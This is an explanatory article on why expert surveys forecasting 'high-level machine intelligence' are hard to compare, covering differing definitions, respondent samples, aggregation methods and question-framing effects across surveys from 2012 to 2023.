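# Why expert surveys on "high-level machine intelligence" are hard to compare

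## What did each survey mean by "high-level machine intelligence"?

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a label for artificial intelligence at roughly human level. Two Oxford philosophers, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, coined it for a survey of experts in 2012 and 2013, and several research teams have since asked AI researchers when they expect HLMI or something close to it. The usual summary of such a survey is its 50% date, the year by which the respondents as a group give the event an even chance of having happened. Four of these dates are often listed together: 2040, 2061, 2060 and 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still gives 2047 as the result of the 2023 survey.

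The definition of HLMI changed between surveys, so respondents were dating different events rather than revising one forecast. Even when two surveys produced the same date, it could refer to different events. Two surveys produced 2061, one about most professions and the other about every task. Two more produced 2060, one about 90% of tasks and the other about all of them.

### The definitions

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) defined HLMI as a machine intelligence that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They wanted a new term because existing ones, such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", would have tied the questionnaire to particular groups or opinions. "Human-level intelligence" seemed to them elusive and likely to meet resistance, so they defined HLMI by behavior, specifically the jobs a machine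 can do.

Müller and Bostrom's definition still left "typical human" and "most" open to interpretation. One expert wrote back that they could not say what a "typical human" is, and needed persuading to answer. Müller and Bostrom also conceded that it might have been better to specify "most", which could mean most professions on a list or "the professions most working people do". These readings can easily differ, since a few large occupations employ many people. A machine that mastered shop work, driving, cleaning and office administration might be able to do the jobs of a large share of workers while covering only a small fraction of professions.

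Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reused this definition in a survey of AI and robotics researchers. The 2016 survey led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts also started from it but set a stricter standard. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports that survey, defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". The full wording, in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), also told respondents to ignore aspects of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

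The team wanted its definition to capture what people commonly mean by "human-level AI" or "general AI". AI Impacts gave another motive, a fear that people had read the older definition as a fairly low level of performance. Grace and colleagues noted that, all else being equal, surveys with the less demanding definition should yield earlier dates. Yet in the same paper they described Walsh's question as "almost identical to ours", even though Walsh had used the older definition that they had tightened.

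AI Impacts kept the 2016 wording for its 2022 and 2023 surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of both.

The 2019 survey is the easiest to misreport because it used two definitions. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, gave their main sample of 289 researchers a new definition, under which HLMI arrives when machines are "collectively able" to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks "better than the median human paid to do that task in 2019". The relevant tasks are those in O\*NET, a widely used American database of what each occupation involves, excluding tasks that law or culture reserves for humans. The team also gave the 2016 wording to 49 people who had answered the 2016 survey, so that their two answers would be comparable.

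Only the 49 were given the "every task" definition, so it is wrong to report, as people often do, that this survey used it. The main sample was given an easier target, because machines that beat human workers at every task also beat the median worker at 90% of them, but the reverse does not follow. The paper's wording makes this mistake easy. Its abstract combines the two definitions as "every or almost every task", and the paper calls the new version "human-level" and the old one "high-level" machine intelligence but abbreviates both to HLMI.

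*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) also belongs with these surveys, although its respondents never saw the term HLMI. It asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that humans are currently paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. For 90% and 99%, it asked once about many narrow systems taken together and once about a single broadly capable system.

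| Answered | Published | Who was asked | Answers | Definition | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2016, Müller and Bostrom | Attendees of conferences on AI theory and on artificial general intelligence; Greek AI association; 100 most-cited AI authors | 170 | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | 2017, Grace and colleagues | Authors at two machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML | 259 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
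| 2017 | 2017, Walsh | AI conference authors; robotics authors and fellows | 200 (AI); 101 (robotics) | Same as 2012–13 | 2061 (AI); 2065 (robotics) |
| 2018 | 2019, Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Attendees of ICML, IJCAI and a conference on human-level AI | 164 | 90% or 99% of paid human tasks, at or above the level of a typical human | 90%: about 2043 (many systems), 2051 (one system); 99%: about 2068, 2074 |
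| 2019, main sample | 2022, Zhang and colleagues | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 289 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median human paid to do them | 2060 |
| 2019, recontacted | 2022, Zhang and colleagues | Respondents to the 2016 survey | 49 | Same as 2016 | 2076 |
| 2022 | 2025, Grace and colleagues | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 461 | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2025, Grace and colleagues | Authors at six AI venues | 1,714 | Same as 2016 | 2047 |

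The answer counts are for the HLMI question alone. In 2023, for example, 2,778 people took part, but each saw only a random part of the questionnaire. The 2018 survey reports numbers of years rather than dates, so the table counts forward from 2018.

### Tasks, professions and yardsticks

"Every task" is the most demanding of the three definitions. "Most professions" and "90% of tasks" can't be ranked against each other by difficulty, because one is based on professions and the other on tasks.

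Gruetzemacher and colleagues illustrate the difference by noting that AI might do half of what a lawyer does without replacing the lawyer. The same can happen across an economy. Suppose there are 100 occupations with 20 tasks each, and machines fail at exactly one task in every occupation. They can do 1,900 of the 2,000 tasks, or 95%, which is enough to meet the main sample's 2019 definition. But they can't fully carry out any occupation, so HLMI has not arrived under Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 definition. Now suppose machines can do every task in 60 of the occupations and none in the other 40. They meet Müller and Bostrom's definition because they can carry out most professions, but they do only 60% of the tasks, which is too few for the 2019 definition.

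So either event could come first, and a respondent's date for one does not limit their date for the other. The example assumes that carrying out a profession means doing all of its tasks, and respondents may have been more lenient. The AI Impacts surveys also separately asked some respondents about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which covers all occupations, and those respondents gave far later dates.

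Counting tasks raises a problem similar to the one with "most." The 2019 wording does not specify whether a task that fills half of a nurse's day counts for more than one that comes up twice a year. If the 10% of tasks that machines still can't do take up a third of all working hours, a great deal of human labor will still be needed after the threshold is passed.

The surveys also differ in which humans they compare machines to. A typical human cannot perform surgery or draft a contract, so "at least as well as a typical human", taken literally, is a very low bar for skilled work. Most respondents presumably pictured a typical surgeon or lawyer, but the wording does not specify this. Zhang and colleagues removed the ambiguity for their main sample by specifying the median person paid to do the task, and they set 2019 as the year of comparison. AI Impacts asked about machines doing better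 than "human workers", without specifying whether that meant an average worker or the best one.

Only the AI Impacts wording includes cost. A machine that read scans better than the median radiologist, but cost ten times the radiologist's salary, could count toward HLMI in the 2012–13 survey and for the main sample of 2019, but not in 2016, 2022 or 2023. More recent forecasters have used other definitions. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the expert panel LEAP defined artificial general intelligence as beating the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast was 2050.

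Finally, the definitions differ on whether HLMI must be a single system. Müller and Bostrom defined it as a single intelligence that can do most professions. The main sample in the 2019 survey had to consider what machines can do "collectively", so a thousand specialized programs would qualify as well as one general system. The AI Impacts wording leaves this open, though readers could easily take its plural "machines" to include a collection of specialized systems. Responses to the 2018 survey give some idea of how much the distinction matters. For 90% of tasks, respondents expected a single broad system about eight years later than a collection of narrow ones.

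### From individual answers to one date

Nobody in these surveys simply named the year in which they expected HLMI. Respondents gave three points, each pairing a time with a probability, and the researchers used two formats to get them. A fixed-probabilities question supplies the probability and asks for the time: in how many years will there be a 10% chance of HLMI, a 50% chance, a 90% chance? A fixed-years question supplies the time and asks for the probability: how likely is HLMI within 10 years, 20 years, 40 years? (The last figure should have been 50. AI Impacts made the slip in 2016 and kept it in later surveys for consistency.)

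Fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions both measure how a person's probability of HLMI rises over time. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should say so in either format. In practice, answers to fixed-years questions imply later dates, twice as far off in the 2023 survey. Müller and Bostrom, Walsh, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues used fixed probabilities for their HLMI-type questions. The AI Impacts teams and Zhang and colleagues used both formats, giving each to some of their respondents.

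Müller and Bostrom used the median of the respondents' 50% years, 2040, as the group date. The mean was later, at 2081, because respondents could choose years as late as 5000 and a few very late answers pull a mean upward.

That method does not work for fixed-years answers, which need not include a 50% year at all. For the 2016 survey Grace and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters, one for shape and one for scale. The fitted curve gives a probability for every year, including years the person never mentioned. The team then averaged these probabilities across people, year by year. If *Fᵢ(t)* is the probability that person *i* gives to HLMI by year *t*, the group's curve is

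*F(t)* = (*F₁(t)* + *F₂(t)* + … + *Fₙ(t)*) / *n*

This is the aggregate forecast, and its 50% date is the year when *F(t)* reaches one half. The later AI Impacts surveys use the same procedure.

An aggregate date may differ from the middle respondent's date. If three people give probabilities of 80%, 50% and 5% for HLMI by 2050, the middle person's 50% year is 2050. But the average probability for 2050 is 45%, so the average reaches 50% later.

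Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to each person's answers but combined the curves differently, using the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter to build one curve for the group. They preferred this method because it is less sensitive to outliers and there is evidence that it makes forecasts more accurate. The choice hardly changed the 50% date in their own data, but when they reanalyzed the 2016 answers this way, the date moved from 2061 to 2058.

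None of these methods works well for respondents who think HLMI will never come. In 2012–13, seven respondents ticked "never" for the 50% mark, and Müller and Bostrom left them out of the median. In 2022, the AI Impacts team replaced "never" with the latest year that any other respondent gave. In 2023, the team entered it as 100 million years, because a gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually.

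## How far can wording alone move the answer?

Surveys that use different definitions usually also differ in year, respondents and method, so any of these could explain why their dates differ. Experiments within a single survey rule out most causes other than wording. The AI Impacts surveys gave each respondent a random selection of the questions, so the people who answered any one question are an unbiased sample of everyone who took part, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. If two such groups give very different dates, the cause is almost certainly what they were asked.

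### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two main ways. Most respondents got the HLMI question, which covers every task, and a smaller group got a question about full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. AI Impacts told both groups to think about feasibility rather than adoption.

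FAOL should come no later than HLMI. An occupation is either one complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so once machines outdo people at every task, no occupation is left that they can't take over. AI Impacts puts it strongly, writing that HLMI is "logically required" to come after FAOL. In terms of probability, for any year *t*,

*P*(FAOL by *t*) ≥ *P*(HLMI by *t*)

and the 50% date for FAOL should be the same as the date for HLMI, or earlier.

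The answers came out the other way round. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found an aggregate 50% date 45 years away for HLMI and 122 years away for FAOL. The same reversal appeared in 2022 and 2023, as the figures that Grace and colleagues published in 2025 show:

| Survey | Answers (HLMI, FAOL) | 10% date, HLMI | 10% date, FAOL | 50% date, HLMI | 50% date, FAOL | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
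| 2016 | 259, 97 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 461, 202 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 1,714, 774 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) does not come from any one regional group. In 2016, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia put HLMI 30 years away and FAOL 104 years away. For those who had taken theirs in North America, the figures were 74 and 169 years.

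The exact size of the gap deserves less trust than its direction. Half of the respondents got the fixed-years format, which never asked about anything more than 50 years ahead, so an FAOL date in the 2100s depends heavily on how the fitted curves behave beyond the answers. The simple medians from 2016 avoid this problem because they involve no curves. Among people who got the fixed-probabilities format, the median time to a 50% chance was 40 years for HLMI and 90 years for FAOL. (The published paper gives 100 for the second figure.)

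In the fixed-years format, the median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and FAOL a 0.01% chance. AI Impacts described this as a factor of a thousand, but a tiny change in the FAOL answer would change that ratio a lot. Only about 50 people answered the FAOL question, and if their median answer had been 0.1%, the factor would have been a hundred. The longer time spans are a better guide, with HLMI given a 30% chance within 40 years and FAOL a 3% chance within 50.

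AI Impacts also tried a third, indirect approach. It asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time, then projected the same pace forward. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because the projection is about single research areas and nobody knows how many of them must reach human level before machines can do everything.

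### Why might occupations come out later?

Grace and colleagues write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." They add that the gap would seem to be a framing effect if HLMI and FAOL are the same event. Of the several possible explanations, some fit the rest of the survey answers better than others.

One difference between the groups is the questions that came before FAOL. Respondents in the FAOL group first estimated when four occupations would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, and made the same estimates for it. They gave three numbers for each occupation, so they had made fifteen estimates before they reached FAOL. The HLMI group was not asked these questions first.

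The lead-in to the FAOL question could affect answers in two ways. People like their answers to be consistent, so someone who has just given a series of ever later dates may feel that "all occupations" has to be later still. The lead-in also made respondents look for a hard case. In 2016 the median time to a 50% chance of automating the occupation they expected to be last was 100 years, and anyone who believes that can't sensibly put FAOL much earlier. If the second explanation is right, the FAOL answers might be more considered, since people asked about "every task" may never have thought of the hardest one.

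AI Impacts also asked the HLMI group, but not the FAOL group, to suppose that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". A respondent who expects a catastrophic war or the collapse of research funding could therefore give FAOL a later date than HLMI without being inconsistent.

But for this to explain the gap, respondents would have to think disruption almost certain. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years if science goes on undisturbed. They should then give FAOL within 40 years at least a 30% chance multiplied by the chance that science goes on undisturbed. The median respondent gave FAOL only a 3% chance, even within 50 years. To match that, the chance of undisturbed science could be no higher than 10%. It is hard to believe that most machine learning researchers in 2016 saw a 90% risk of major disruption to science, or that they read the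 instructions closely enough for the missing sentence to have such an effect.

Physical work might also explain the gap, but respondents' other answers don't fit this explanation well. "Task" may bring to mind something done at a computer, while "occupation" brings to mind plumbers and nurses, whose work is partly manual. The gap would then mean that respondents expect robots to trail software by half a century or more. Yet in 2016 the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities format expected even odds of automating truck drivers in 10 years, surgeons in 30 and AI researchers in 50. In 2023, when people named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, their most common choices were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare (56).

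Respondents may also have read adoption into the question despite the instruction not to. "Full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody has a job, whereas "high-level machine intelligence" sounds like a property of machines. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that the gap would make sense if people expect humans to bar AI from fully taking over at least one job. A single protected occupation would be enough to delay FAOL. This reading implies that employers would still hire people for more than 50 years after machines could do any job better and more cheaply. Some respondents may believe that, but it would not explain why they predict such a late date for automating the job of AI researcher, since few people expect laws or customers to require that a human do it.

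The most convincing explanation is that respondents understood "task" more narrowly than AI Impacts did. The surveys' designers meant the word to be broad enough to include a whole occupation as one complicated task. In ordinary use, a task is more often a well-defined piece of work with a recognizable end, such as translating a document or folding a shirt. Much of what people do in a job isn't like that. An AI researcher has to decide which problem is worth a year's work, notice when a result looks wrong, and keep colleagues working toward roughly the same goal. So a machine might be able to do every task a manager could list and still fail at the job.

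This would explain why respondents gave single occupations later dates than "every task". In 2016 the median for AI researcher was ten years later than the median for HLMI, and in 2023 the aggregate dates for both surgeon and AI researcher were later than the date for HLMI. The explanation fits less well with another 2023 result. Solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, also got a later date than HLMI, although it was one of the 39 specific tasks and not an occupation. Some respondents probably did not think of the hardest tasks when they answered about every task.

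These explanations can all be true, and the surveys can't separate them because the FAOL question always came with its lead-in and without the assumption about science. Giving the lead-in to a random half of the FAOL group would show how much of the gap it causes. Asking some people about both HLMI and FAOL would show whether they see them as different.

If respondents understood "task" as broadly as AI Impacts intended, they contradicted themselves as a group, and the gap is a framing effect. If they understood it more narrowly, the inequality above doesn't hold for the events they had in mind, and part of the gap is a real difference between those events.

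### Asking for a year or for a probability

Asking for a year instead of a probability can change the answer, even though the event is the same in both formats. In 2016, the median respondent who was asked when HLMI would reach a 50% chance said in 40 years. The median respondent who was asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years said 30%. If the two groups held the same views, the second median should have been 50%, because half of the first group gave HLMI at least a 50% chance within 40 years.

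The same check works wherever the two formats cover the same number of years. The figures below are the 2016 medians that AI Impacts reported.

| Event | Time span | Chance according to the fixed-probabilities group | Chance according to the fixed-years group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver automatable | 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver automatable | 20 years | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson automatable | 20 years | 90% | 60% |
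| Surgeon automatable | 10 years | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon automatable | 50 years | 90% | 50% |
| HLMI | 40 years | 50% | 30% |
| AI researcher automatable | 50 years | 50% | 10% |
| FAOL | 50 years | 10% | 3% |

The two groups agree only about truck drivers in ten years' time. On every other question, the fixed-years group is more skeptical, and the widest disagreements are about spans of 40 or 50 years. Perhaps people have firmer views about the next decade, so the form of the question affects their answers less. AI Impacts had earlier found the same pattern among workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, so it isn't unique to AI researchers.

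The effect appeared again in 2023, when far more people answered. In aggregate, the 875 respondents given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the 837 given fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups to get the headline date of 2047. Used alone, the first format would have given a headline date of about 2040, and the second about 2057.

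Zhang and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2019, with their own definition of HLMI. They used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of the format while holding constant things such as a respondent's gender, region and citations. They write that fixed probabilities made timelines "57% shorter". This appears to be a slip. The number comes from a coefficient of −0.570 on the logarithm of the time to a 50% chance, and a coefficient on a logarithm is not a percentage. Assuming natural logarithms, the ratio between the two formats is

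*e*^(−0.570) ≈ 0.57

so timelines were 57% *as long*, or about 43% shorter. The paper's supplement does not name the base, but the size of the other numbers settles it. The model's starting values, from which it adds or subtracts the effects, run from about 2.9 to 4.2. As natural logarithms these correspond to between 18 and 67 years, which is reasonable. In base 10 the highest would be about 16,000 years. The same conversion applied to the 2016 survey, where Grace and colleagues report a coefficient of −0.341, gives timelines about 29% shorter.

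Zhang and colleagues ask anyone citing their regression to mention that none of its significant results would survive a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers test many possible effects at once. This is a serious problem for unexpected effects found among a dozen variables, but less so for the effect of question format, because the researchers assigned the format at random and the 2016 survey had already shown which direction to expect.

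The same difference appears in the small group of recontacted respondents, who were given the 2016 definition of HLMI. In 2019, the 27 people who were given probabilities and asked for years gave a median of 40 years until a 50% chance of HLMI. The 22 who were given years and asked for probabilities gave a median chance of 10% within 40 years.

Nobody has established why this happens. One possible reason is that a fixed-probabilities question requires respondents to give a year for 50% and another for 90%, even if they doubt the event will ever become that likely. A fixed-years question lets the same people give a low probability for all three years. It also isn't known which format is more accurate. Grace and colleagues found "no clear guidance" in the forecasting literature, so they averaged the two. The average is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't match either group's answers.

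The two effects also add up. In the 2016 survey, researchers from the same two conferences gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing humans at everything within 40 years when the question was about tasks and fixed the probabilities, but a 3% chance within 50 years when it was about occupations and fixed the years.

### Raising the threshold

A change in wording can also change the event being forecast, so a careful respondent should give different answers. The best example is the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, which asked the same people about all three of its thresholds, 50%, 90% and 99% of paid human tasks. For many systems taken together, the median times to a 50% chance of reaching these thresholds were 10, 25 and 50 years, respectively.

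The dates should get later as the threshold rises, because any system that can do 99% of tasks can also do 90%, and getting from there to 99% may take much more progress. The difference is therefore not a framing effect. The survey's respondents expected the step from 90% to 99% to take another 25 years, as long as they expected it to take to reach 90%.

When a definition uses the phrase "almost all tasks", two researchers with identical views about the future could therefore give dates 25 years apart, because one took "almost all" to mean 90% of tasks and the other 99%.

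The exact spacing warrants caution because Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed the questions in ascending order, from 50% to 99%, over three pages. Respondents could see the threshold rising, and some may have spread out their answers to match, much as the lead-in about occupations may have pushed FAOL later. Asking separate groups about one threshold each would have avoided this.

The other reason is that the researchers left out answers that amounted to "never", which they could not use as numbers. When the question was about many systems working together, fifteen respondents gave such answers for 99% of tasks, compared with six for 90% and five for 50%. Leaving them out removes more skeptics from the 99% forecast than from the others, so the true gap between the thresholds may be somewhat larger than the gap between the medians.

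A separate question in the survey provides a small check on consistency. Respondents estimated what share of human tasks AI could feasibly do at the time, in five years and in ten years. The medians were 21.5%, 40% and 60%. A straight line between the last two reaches 50% after about seven and a half years, while the answer to the direct question about 50% of tasks was ten years. The two results differ by two or three years, far less than the 40 years between the 50% and 99% thresholds.

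## What goes wrong when the median dates are put in a row?

In chronological order, the median dates look like a record of changing opinion. Researchers seem to have grown more cautious between 2012–13 and 2016, when the median went from 2040 to 2061, and then to have held steady until 2019. Survey teams have drawn both conclusions. Zhang and colleagues, looking back over 19 surveys, write that since 2016 forecasts "have shifted farther into the future", and they present their own 2019 result as evidence of stability. They mention in a footnote that definitions varied between surveys, but don't estimate how much of the shift this explains.

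### From 2040 to 2061

The 2016 survey used a harder target than Müller and Bostrom did, which alone should produce a later date. Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, called the late dates surprising after several years of progress in machine learning, but less surprising given that the team had changed the definition.

Walsh's 2017 survey can test this explanation because it kept Müller and Bostrom's wording. If the harder definition were the whole reason for the later date, Walsh's respondents should have given a median close to 2040. Instead, the median was 2061 for AI researchers and 2065 for robotics researchers. Their dates for a 10% and a 90% chance were also all at least a decade later than in 2012–13. So the definition can't explain the whole gap.

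Part of the remaining difference between the medians comes from who answered. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a field whose researchers try to build general rather than specialized AI. Walsh suspected that such people would be predisposed to expect HLMI early. The conference attendees were also the most willing to reply.

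| Group | Answers | Response rate | Median 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 |

The overall median is the same as the AGI group's, and the other three groups' medians are eight to ten years later. Müller and Bostrom gave the result as "around 2040-2050" in their abstract, but lists of medians include only the early end of that range.

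Skeptics may also have been less likely to respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy and theory conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These did not suggest that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to be sure.

The choice of respondents can move the median date by as much as the entire gap between the 2012–13 and 2016 medians. Besides surveying experts, Walsh collected 548 responses from readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. They answered the same HLMI question, and their median was 2039, which is 22 years earlier than the AI researchers' and almost the same as Müller and Bostrom's.

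Walsh's survey is an imperfect control because the HLMI question came last. In the seven questions before it, respondents classified 70 occupations by whether they were at risk of automation in the next two decades. The median AI researcher put 33 at risk, leaving 37 that seemed safe for at least 20 years. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had only picked promising research approaches from a list before they were asked about HLMI. In the AI Impacts surveys, respondents gave much later dates after questions about particular occupations, and the same may have happened in Walsh's survey. Walsh had no comparison group that saw the HLMI question first, so this is an inference. The non-experts answered the same seven questions and still gave a median date of 2039, so these questions don't always lead to late dates, though the non-experts might have given even earlier dates without them.

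The exact match between Walsh's 2061 and the 2061 of the 2016 survey also means little. Walsh offered only eight answers: 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, after 2100, and never. Nobody could choose 2061. Walsh calculated it by drawing a straight line between the options on either side of the median. Suppose that 42% of respondents had chosen 2050 or earlier and 60% had chosen 2075 or earlier. The line would then reach 50% at

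2050 + 25 × (50 − 42) / (60 − 42) ≈ 2061

All that the answers themselves establish is that the median lies somewhere between 2050 and 2075.

A fairer comparison between 2012–13 and 2016 would use similar people and the same calculation. Of Müller and Bostrom's groups, the most-cited authors, whose median was 2050, are probably the most similar to the 2016 conference authors. Both surveys asked in what year, or in how many years, the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, and the simple median of those answers in 2016 was 2057, according to Grace. Comparing these medians cuts the gap from 21 years to seven. Counted from the time of each survey, the most-cited authors put HLMI 37 years away and the 2016 respondents 40. The harder definition or chance could easily explain a difference that small, since only 29 of the most-cited authors answered. Walsh's AI researchers fit less well, since they gave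 the easier event a date 11 years later than the most-cited authors did.

Grace and colleagues treated the two questions as almost identical. They compared their median date of 2057 with Walsh's 2061 and 2065 and concluded that their findings on HLMI hold for experts outside machine learning. But Walsh's respondents gave slightly later dates for an easier event, which would make them more skeptical than the machine learning researchers.

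The computer scientist Oren Etzioni also doubted that Müller and Bostrom's sample was typical. In March 2016 he polled 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and 80 replied. Walsh reports that none of them expected "superintelligence" within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never arrive.

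Etzioni asked about an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", which is a far higher bar than doing most jobs as well as a typical person. His result may therefore not conflict with the 2040 date. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent gave a 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. Someone who expected HLMI in 2040 and superintelligence 20 years later would have ticked "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. Walsh warns that the poll's ambiguous question and broad answer options make it very difficult to draw many conclusions.

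### From 2058 to 2060

Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 survey's date with their own method rather than simply taking its headline date. This gave 2058, compared with 2060 for their main sample. They then used randomization tests, which repeatedly shuffle respondents between two surveys to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the real one. In effect, one test measured the area between the two probability curves, and the other measured the widest vertical distance between them. Neither found a significant difference.

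But the two curves describe different events. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) objects that Zhang and colleagues "reworded or altered many questions", including the definition of HLMI, so much of their data is "not directly comparable" to the 2016 and 2022 results, especially since wording had already proved so important.

The objection also undermines the claim that opinion was stable. The main 2019 sample had an easier target, more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, so researchers whose views had not changed should have given an earlier date. An unchanged date suggests that they had become more cautious, unless something else pushed the 2019 answers later. One possible cause is that the 2016 respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but the main 2019 sample was not. Anyone who took the risk of war or economic collapse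 seriously would then have given a later date in 2019, though probably not much later.

Only the recontacted group answered the same question twice. Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people who had taken part in 2016, received 84 replies, and could match 49 of them to earlier answers. These 49 saw the same definition and question format as in 2016. Over three years, their aggregate date for HLMI moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076.

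The main tests did not find this change significant. When Zhang and colleagues tested the two question formats separately, the fixed-years answers gave a *p*-value of 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the fixed-probabilities answers gave 0.86. One low value among several tests on a few dozen people is weak evidence of a shift, but the results are also weak evidence of stability, because a sample of 49 could easily miss a real change of 14 years. In their conclusion, they claim stability and mention the lack of significant change, but they also call for larger samples to find out whether the later dates are a real effect.

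The recontacted group also gives a hint of the new definition's effect. In the 2019 survey, the recontacted researchers, who saw the "every task" wording, gave a median date of 2076, while those who saw the 90% wording gave 2060. The 16-year difference is in the expected direction, but it may not all come from the wording, since the groups were not randomly assigned and the recontacted researchers had already given slightly later dates than the full sample in 2016.

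Other answers in the same survey suggest that opinion may have changed. For 13 of 18 narrower milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, the main sample gave earlier dates than researchers had in 2016, even though the 2019 question asked when someone would achieve the milestone and make it public, and the 2016 question asked only when it would be feasible. Statistical tests of these changes gave mixed results.

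### Several dates from one survey

A two-year change is also smaller than the differences produced by calculating one survey's date in different ways. For the 2016 survey, 2057, 2058 and 2061 are all in common use. Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023) adds two more dates, taken from a published chart that shows the question formats separately.

| 2016 date | Answers used | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
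| 2054 | Fixed probabilities | Average of the fitted curves |
| 2057 | Fixed probabilities | Simple median, no curves |
| 2058 | Both formats | One curve from the median shape and scale |
| 2061 | Both formats | Average of the fitted curves |
| 2068 | Fixed years | Average of the fitted curves |

(The simple median was 40 years, which should give 2056. Grace probably counted from 2017, when the post with the 2057 date appeared.)

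Grace and colleagues use two of these dates in a single paper. Their main result is 45 years, or 2061, but they compare Walsh's medians with 2057. This is reasonable, because Walsh also fixed the probabilities and reported medians, but it means a reader can correctly cite either date from the paper.

The choice of which median date to use for a survey can reverse the direction of a trend. Compared with the 2019 survey's date of 2060, a 2016 date of 2057 suggests that HLMI moved three years further away, while 2061 suggests that it came a year closer. The dates reported for the 2022 survey also vary, but by less. AI Impacts first reported 2059, the 2025 paper gives 2060, and Our World in Data gives 2061, using the 356 respondents with complete answers.

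### Charts and reviews that merge definitions

Our World in Data's article also has a prominent chart that combines surveys with different definitions. It shows when 812 experts from the 2018, 2019 and 2022 surveys expected a 50% chance of human-level AI, next to forecasts from other sources. According to the accompanying text, the surveys came to similar conclusions.

That similarity depends partly on which question the chart takes from the 2018 survey, whose respondents gave dates for several thresholds. Our World in Data used 99% of human tasks, which gives a median of about 2068. The 90% threshold is closer to the 2019 definition and would have given about 2043. Using 99% is also reasonable because it is closer to the "every task" wording of the 2022 survey, but no single threshold matches both of the other surveys.

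The Our World in Data article quotes the definitions at length, explains the choice of 99%, discusses framing effects, and warns that definitions "differ very much" across the forecasts it shows. But most of the detail is in an appendix, so people who see only the chart will miss it.

AI Impacts has a similar chart of medians from surveys held between 2009 and 2022, which it describes as "collapsing a few slightly different definitions", but the definitions differ more than "slightly" suggests. Müller and Bostrom report that the 2009 survey asked when machines would pass a Turing test, pass a third-grade exam and do Nobel-level research, and the 50% dates were 2040, 2030 and 2045 respectively. The chart also includes the 2019 survey, although AI Impacts considers much of that survey's data not directly comparable with its own. However, the chart shows Müller and Bostrom's four groups separately,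 so the AGI researchers don't dominate the result. It also leaves out fixed-years answers, and the text beside it notes that fixed probabilities tend to produce earlier dates.

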